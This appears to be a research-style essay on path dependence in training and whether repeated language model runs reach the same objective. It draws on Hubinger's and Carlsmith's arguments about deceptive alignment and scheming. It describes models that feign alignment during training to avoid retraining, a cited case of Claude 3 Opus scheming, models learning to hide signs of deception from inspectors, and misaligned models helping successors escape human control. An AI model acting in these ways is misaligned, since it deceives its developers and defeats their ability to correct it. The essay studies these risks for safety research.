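Each of these repeated language model experiments started all its runs from the same pretrained model, so they test only the last stage of training. The shared starting point may make the runs look more alike than if researchers had repeated the whole process. In Yang and Park's small transformers, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, but those experiments tested geometry, so the result may not hold for values.

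Very little published work pretrains a large language model more than once on the same data and then compares the objectives of the resulting models. Even fine-tuning large models several times is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases, notes that comparisons across fine-tuning runs are rare. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained several models separately and found that differences in their alignment survived identical later training, but it varied the pretraining text about AI, not the seed.

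The closest comparison of pretraining seeds concerns refusals rather than goals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same safety training. They found that which harmful requests a model refused depended mainly on its pretraining run, while how often it refused depended more on its pretraining data.

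## The argument from a shared order to a shared objective

Direct evidence about the goals of large models is scarce, so alignment researchers have also tried to predict goals from how training works. Much of that discussion concerns deceptive alignment. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, defines a deceptively aligned model as one that looks aligned in training because it is trying to look aligned, as a means to some other end. For example, a model that wanted gold coins might do exactly what its developers asked until they deployed it, because otherwise they would retrain it. Throughout training it would behave like a model that really shared their goal, so the developers could not use training scores to tell the two apart. Which one they got would depend on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

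In 2022, Hubinger judged that language models such as GPT-3 weren't aware enough of their own situation to do this. In 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a partial example. The model schemed on behalf of animal welfare in some contexts and harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemed in general.

### Hubinger's two scenarios

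If training is highly path dependent, different runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned along the way. As evidence, Hubinger cites the 100 copies of BERT that generalized differently, and reinforcement learning experiments in which the same setup sometimes works and sometimes leaves the agent having learned almost nothing.

Under low path dependence, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early in training. Evidence for this includes grokking, where networks eventually converge on an exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this scenario.

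The order of learning matters only under high path dependence. In Hubinger's account, a model first picks up proxies, which are rough goals that usually earn reward, such as running to the right in CoinRun. Training then improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, and that knowledge eventually includes the training process itself. He considers three ways this could end:

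- Internal alignment: the proxies become exactly right before the model understands the training process. Deception would then bring no gain in score, so gradient descent wouldn't push the model towards it.
- Corrigible alignment: the model comes to understand the training process while its proxies are still faulty. Gradient descent replaces them with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want.
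- Deceptive alignment: the proxies are again still faulty, but gradient descent turns them into long-term goals. The model works out that good behaviour now will serve those goals later, and its score rises at once.

Hubinger thinks internal alignment is unlikely because the model would have to perfect its proxy before it learned much about the world. Perfecting a proxy that already works most of the time improves performance only a little, while better knowledge of the world helps with almost everything. Corrigible alignment needs many small corrections to the model's pointer to the objective. He compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Deceptive alignment needs only one fairly simple change, so he expects training to produce it.

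Under low path dependence, Hubinger ignores the order and compares the finished models. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal, as long as it is a long-term one, whereas an aligned model has to specify something complicated. But the deceptive model is slower, because it has to work out each time that cooperating serves its goal. He expects simplicity to matter more than speed. In translation experiments, the smallest models able to fit the training data did worst on new text, so he doubts that developers will favour training methods that select for minimal computation.

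He therefore expects deceptive alignment by default in both scenarios, and which one holds mainly affects what developers can do about it. The argument depends on his assumption that gradient descent has consistent biases. His example is a network that can sort objects by colour or by shape and always sorts by colour. Later experiments with maze agents found much less consistent biases.

### Eight properties under one name

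In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) divide path dependence into eight properties:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do final models differ when only the seed changes? |
| B. Sensitivity to the setup | How much do they differ when two laboratories use the same broad method with different details? |
| C. Distinct clusters | Do models fall into a few separate types, or along a continuous range? |
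| D. Stability of clusters | Does a run that enters a cluster early stay there, even after a small disturbance? |
| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can researchers pause a run and tell how it will end? |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | How much does a deliberate early change affect the final model? |
| G. Survival of circuits | Do circuits that form early last until the end? |
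| H. Closed-form bias | Can researchers tell which of two solutions is likelier by inspecting them, without retracing the steps of training? |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect, without proof, that these properties go together, but some of them don't. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds follow nearly the same path, so they score low on property A. They still score high on property F, because blurring the images early in training can permanently damage them. In Yang and Park's small transformers, though, A and E were both high, because the seed mattered a lot and an intermediate checkpoint largely predicted how well a run would generalize.

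Even property A covers several things, because a seed can leave a lasting trace unrelated to goals. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models can retain a fingerprint of their training seed.

One commenter on the essay argued that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, not of machine learning as a whole, so developers could choose how much of it they want. Liu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions support this. They started from 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions brought them all to about 0.5, so their earlier training hardly affected the score. DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they had started. With some sequences that included GRPO, no mix of opinions could bring the most partisan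 models back to neutral.

### Carlsmith's three questions

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates three questions about path dependence: whether a different random initialization would give an importantly different result, whether a slightly different training process would, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model step by step instead of jumping straight to a finished one.

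The last question is easy to confuse with the first. Carlsmith discusses work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, who found that gradient descent sometimes behaves roughly like drawing random weights over and over until a network fits the training data. If training worked this way, and 88% of the networks that fit used one rule while 12% used another, training runs would split in the same proportions. The seed would determine which rule a network used, but the order of learning would make no difference, because drawing weights at random involves no learning. This could in principle explain why McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT split into groups of 88 and 12.

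Conversely, every run might reach the same algorithm, as in grokking, only because gradient descent has to build it from parts in a certain order. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which may have failed to produce wheels because it can't build them gradually.

Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter and that this raises the chance of scheming, his term for performing well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks a direct comparison of finished models would favour the honest ones, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. A schemer would therefore most likely arise if the model acquired a suitable goal early and later training failed to change it. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods. Hubinger and Carlsmith agree that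 order could matter but disagree about what would happen if it didn't.

### The inference in three premises

None of these authors argues directly that a shared order implies a shared objective. But it is a tempting inference from the experiments on learning order, and it needs three premises:

1. The features whose order researchers have measured include the ones that settle the objective.
2. Runs learn those particular features in the same order, and don't merely agree on average over a long list.
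3. Runs that learn those features in the same order end with the same objective.

If all three are true, separate runs end with the same objective. If any is false, the runs might still share an objective, but their shared learning order wouldn't be the reason to think so.

### Premise 1: the features that settle an objective

Researchers have measured the order in which networks learn images, grammatical skills, word predictions and broad properties of text. Few of these are obviously connected with goals. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that matter for deceptive alignment: goal-directed behaviour, long-term goals, awareness of being in training, and an understanding of the goal the developers intend. Wheaton argues that deception requires a model to become goal-directed before it understands the intended goal, and to acquire long-term goals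 and awareness of training by about the time it understands that goal. Wheaton thinks this order is unlikely, but Hubinger expects a model to learn about its training before its goals are right.

Experiments could help settle this disagreement, but nobody seems to have measured when the four properties appear in repeated training runs. Awareness of being tested is probably the easiest to time, since developers already observe it. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that training on close variants of the tests somewhat increased this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

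The closest existing evidence is discouraging. For some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, the random seed seemed to affect whether truthfulness fell before or after the model learned the coding task.

### Premise 2: agreement on particular pairs

Suppose an objective depends on ten pairs of competing features, and that each pair appears in its usual order in 95% of runs, independently of the others. Two runs agree on any one pair with probability

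0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

and on all ten with probability 0.905¹⁰, or about 37%. Most pairs of runs would therefore differ somewhere that matters, even though every pair of features has a very reliable order.

The best-documented order of specific skills comes from Evanson and colleagues, who found that 46 of 48 language models learned three kinds of sentence in the same order. Even so, the true share of runs that learn them in a different order could be as high as about 13%. These skills also don't compete with one another, and competing features might have a less reliable order.

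### Premise 3: from the same order to the same end

Two runs could learn the same features in the same order and still weight them differently. *The behavioral selection model* explains why a training score may not prevent this. It predicts an AI's motivations from the behaviour that training reinforces, and identifies three kinds of AI that could earn the maximum reward. One pursues reward or something close to it, another pursues a long-term goal that requires it to survive training, and the third has a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce the right behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that an AI's own reflection could also change what it wants, which the model leaves out.

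The link can also fail if a model's objective changes late in training. Carlsmith describes a case in which a model first acquires long-term goals and starts to scheme, but continued pressure for speed then turns it into a model that simply seeks reward. He also describes the opposite case, in which pressure for simple goals turns a reward-seeker into a schemer. In either case, every run would end with the same objective, but the order of learning wouldn't explain why.

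The premise is most plausible where early features block later ones and are never replaced. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to think that early tendencies last, citing evidence that language models resist further training and drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. But even if early tendencies last within each run, they may differ between runs.

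### How little a few agreeing runs can show

Suppose a share d of all training runs would end with a different objective. The chance that none of n independent runs does so is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives the 95% upper limit:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of which deviates | Deviating share could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
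| 299 | 1% |

(The slightly higher figures given earlier, 31% for 10 runs and 7% for 50, come from a two-sided 95% interval.)

Four agreeing runs are therefore compatible with a deviation in half of all runs. Many studies have fewer runs. The three seeds of *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* would give a limit of 63%. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language model agents by reinforcement learning, uses one seed for each of its original main results and two for some additional experiments. Using so few seeds is normal when training is expensive, and it is enough to show that a method can work, but it gives almost no information about how often another run would turn out differently.

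The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model use ten fine-tuning seeds but only one pretraining seed. If the pretraining run determines the objective, the ten runs count as one, and the limit rises from 26% to 95%.

The other assumption is that researchers would notice a deviation. If their tests detect only half of the deviating models, the limit for ten clean runs doubles to 52%. If the tests detect one in ten, ten clean runs rule out nothing. Deceptive alignment is the worst case, because a deceptive model would adjust its behavior to pass the tests.

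### A deliberate change that no seed would produce

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* doubted that current networks show much path dependence, because experiments replicate so well. Another replied that nearly every seed could lead to the same result while a simple, deliberate change led to a different one. The example was a 500-neuron-wide, two-layer network learning to separate two classes of points. Penalizing the size of the weights for only about the first 100 steps produced a different boundary between the classes than ordinary training did, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 more steps.

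Producing an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of selection. If only one random seed in 10¹⁵ led to the unusual result, producing it would take about 50 bits. No one could find it by trying seeds, but a small change to the training procedure might supply all 50 bits by making the result likely.

The first commenter accepted that this was probably possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, since the path makes no difference among ordinary runs. The disagreement is partly about what the term means. Developers constantly change their training procedures, usually to improve performance and without thinking about goals, so agreement between seeds is only somewhat reassuring.

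It isn't clear how far the toy example generalizes. Another commenter pointed out that large models normally train with weight decay, which may strongly influence the solution they reach. Weight decay would have erased the effect of learning order in the simple door classifier.

### Models that influence their own training data

The text used in ordinary pretraining doesn't depend on what the model does, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own actions, so an early accident can change its later training data. One commenter on the essay expected this effect to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety.

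*The behavioral selection model* describes an AI that tries to cheat a few times, gets caught, and never tries again, even though subtler cheating would have earned more reward. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of attempts, and a model gives up if it is caught on its first two. About 9% of runs would then stop cheating and the rest might continue, though all of them had the same abilities, learned in the same order, up to that point. The essay calls this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible, and says its own method of predicting motivations would then be of little use.

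In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an earlier training stage may have in effect removed most of a later stage's training data. Models trained with GRPO and then DPO exaggerated the majority opinion in their data much more than models trained with DPO and then GRPO. This is possibly because DPO makes a model very confident, while GRPO learns by comparing several of the model's own answers. Suppose GRPO compares eight answers to a question with two options. A model that prefers one option with 60% probability gives eight identical answers only about 2% of the time, but at 99% probability it does so 92% of the time. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so GRPO has nothing to learn from them.

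Hubinger replies that learning after deployment doesn't change his argument. He would count everything as training until the model could first do something catastrophic that its developers couldn't correct in time. His definition of deceptive alignment then still works, but the extra variation between runs remains. A shared order in pretraining is therefore weak evidence about a model that has since had a lot of reinforcement learning.

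### A flaw that every run shares

Even if separate runs end with the same objective, it may be the wrong one. Suppose a serious flaw has a 30% chance of appearing. If it appears independently in each run, a developer who trains five models has a 0.2% chance of getting the flaw in all five. If it appears in either all of them or none, that chance is 30%, and comparing the models would not reveal the flaw.

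A shared flaw could also help misaligned systems cooperate. Carlsmith expects an AI model's values to be closer to those of its successor, or of a model that another laboratory trained in a similar way, than to a given human's. If so, a misaligned model might help a later one escape human control without any agreement between them, because their goals would be similar. He considers this one of the more worrying variants of scheming, but adds that different kinds of training might make AI values diverge widely.

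But a shared flaw is easier to study, because researchers who find it in one model know where to look in the others. They can also test a remedy on models that are cheap to train before using it on an expensive one. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the objective is good, and it helps in this way only if researchers can inspect at least one run well enough to find the flaw.

### Checks during training and between laboratories

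Hebbar and Hubinger end with two questions that are more practical than the choice between high and low path dependence: how well a run's middle predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another. They leave open whether the answers tend to go together. The four combinations call for different precautions:

| | Other runs predict the final objective | Other runs don't predict it |
|---|---|---|
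| Early checkpoints predict it | Check one run early and apply the result to similar runs | Check every run early and stop the bad ones |
| Early checkpoints don't predict it | Study a finished model and apply the result to similar runs | Check every finished model separately |

Early checks are especially useful against deception because, as Hubinger points out, a model that still has only crude proxies isn't trying to hide anything from the people inspecting it. He also warns against training a model until visible signs of deception disappear, since that may just teach it to hide them better.

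Carlsmith suggests using the period before a model understands its situation to penalise goals that reach too far into the future. But developers may not know when that period ends, and a model pretrained on large amounts of text may already be near its end. Hebbar and Hubinger add that a correction made halfway through training could be shallow, and later training could remove it.

Safety measures may work better when introduced partway through pretraining than at the very start. *Building morally serious intelligence* describes experiments that varied when they were introduced. Starting roughly 20% to 60% of the way through often made the model most robust, and the benefit was clearest after later fine-tuning.

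Liu and colleagues found another trace of earlier training in models that ended up favouring Democrats. When they partly undid the last stage of training, 59% of the Democratic answers switched to Republican if the model had favoured Republicans after its first stage, compared with only 1% if it had favoured Democrats from the beginning. These models had two stages of training, but the results are a good reason for developers to keep records and checkpoints of each stage.

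If small differences in training procedure can change a model's objective, a laboratory that borrows another's training method can rely on the other's safety results only if it copies the method very exactly. Otherwise, it has to repeat the safety tests. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that if the same differences also harmed the model's abilities, the laboratory would notice a problem. They think it more likely, though, that alignment is more sensitive to these differences than abilities are, in which case a model could work well and still have a different objective.

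There is some evidence of consistency between models from different developers. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied how models settle on particular answers to open-ended requests. The answers favoured by an untuned model from one family predicted which answers alignment training would make dominant in a model from another. But favouring certain answers is very different from having a goal, and models that learn from similar text could easily favour the same ones. A laboratory would still need to test its own model before relying on a result from elsewhere.
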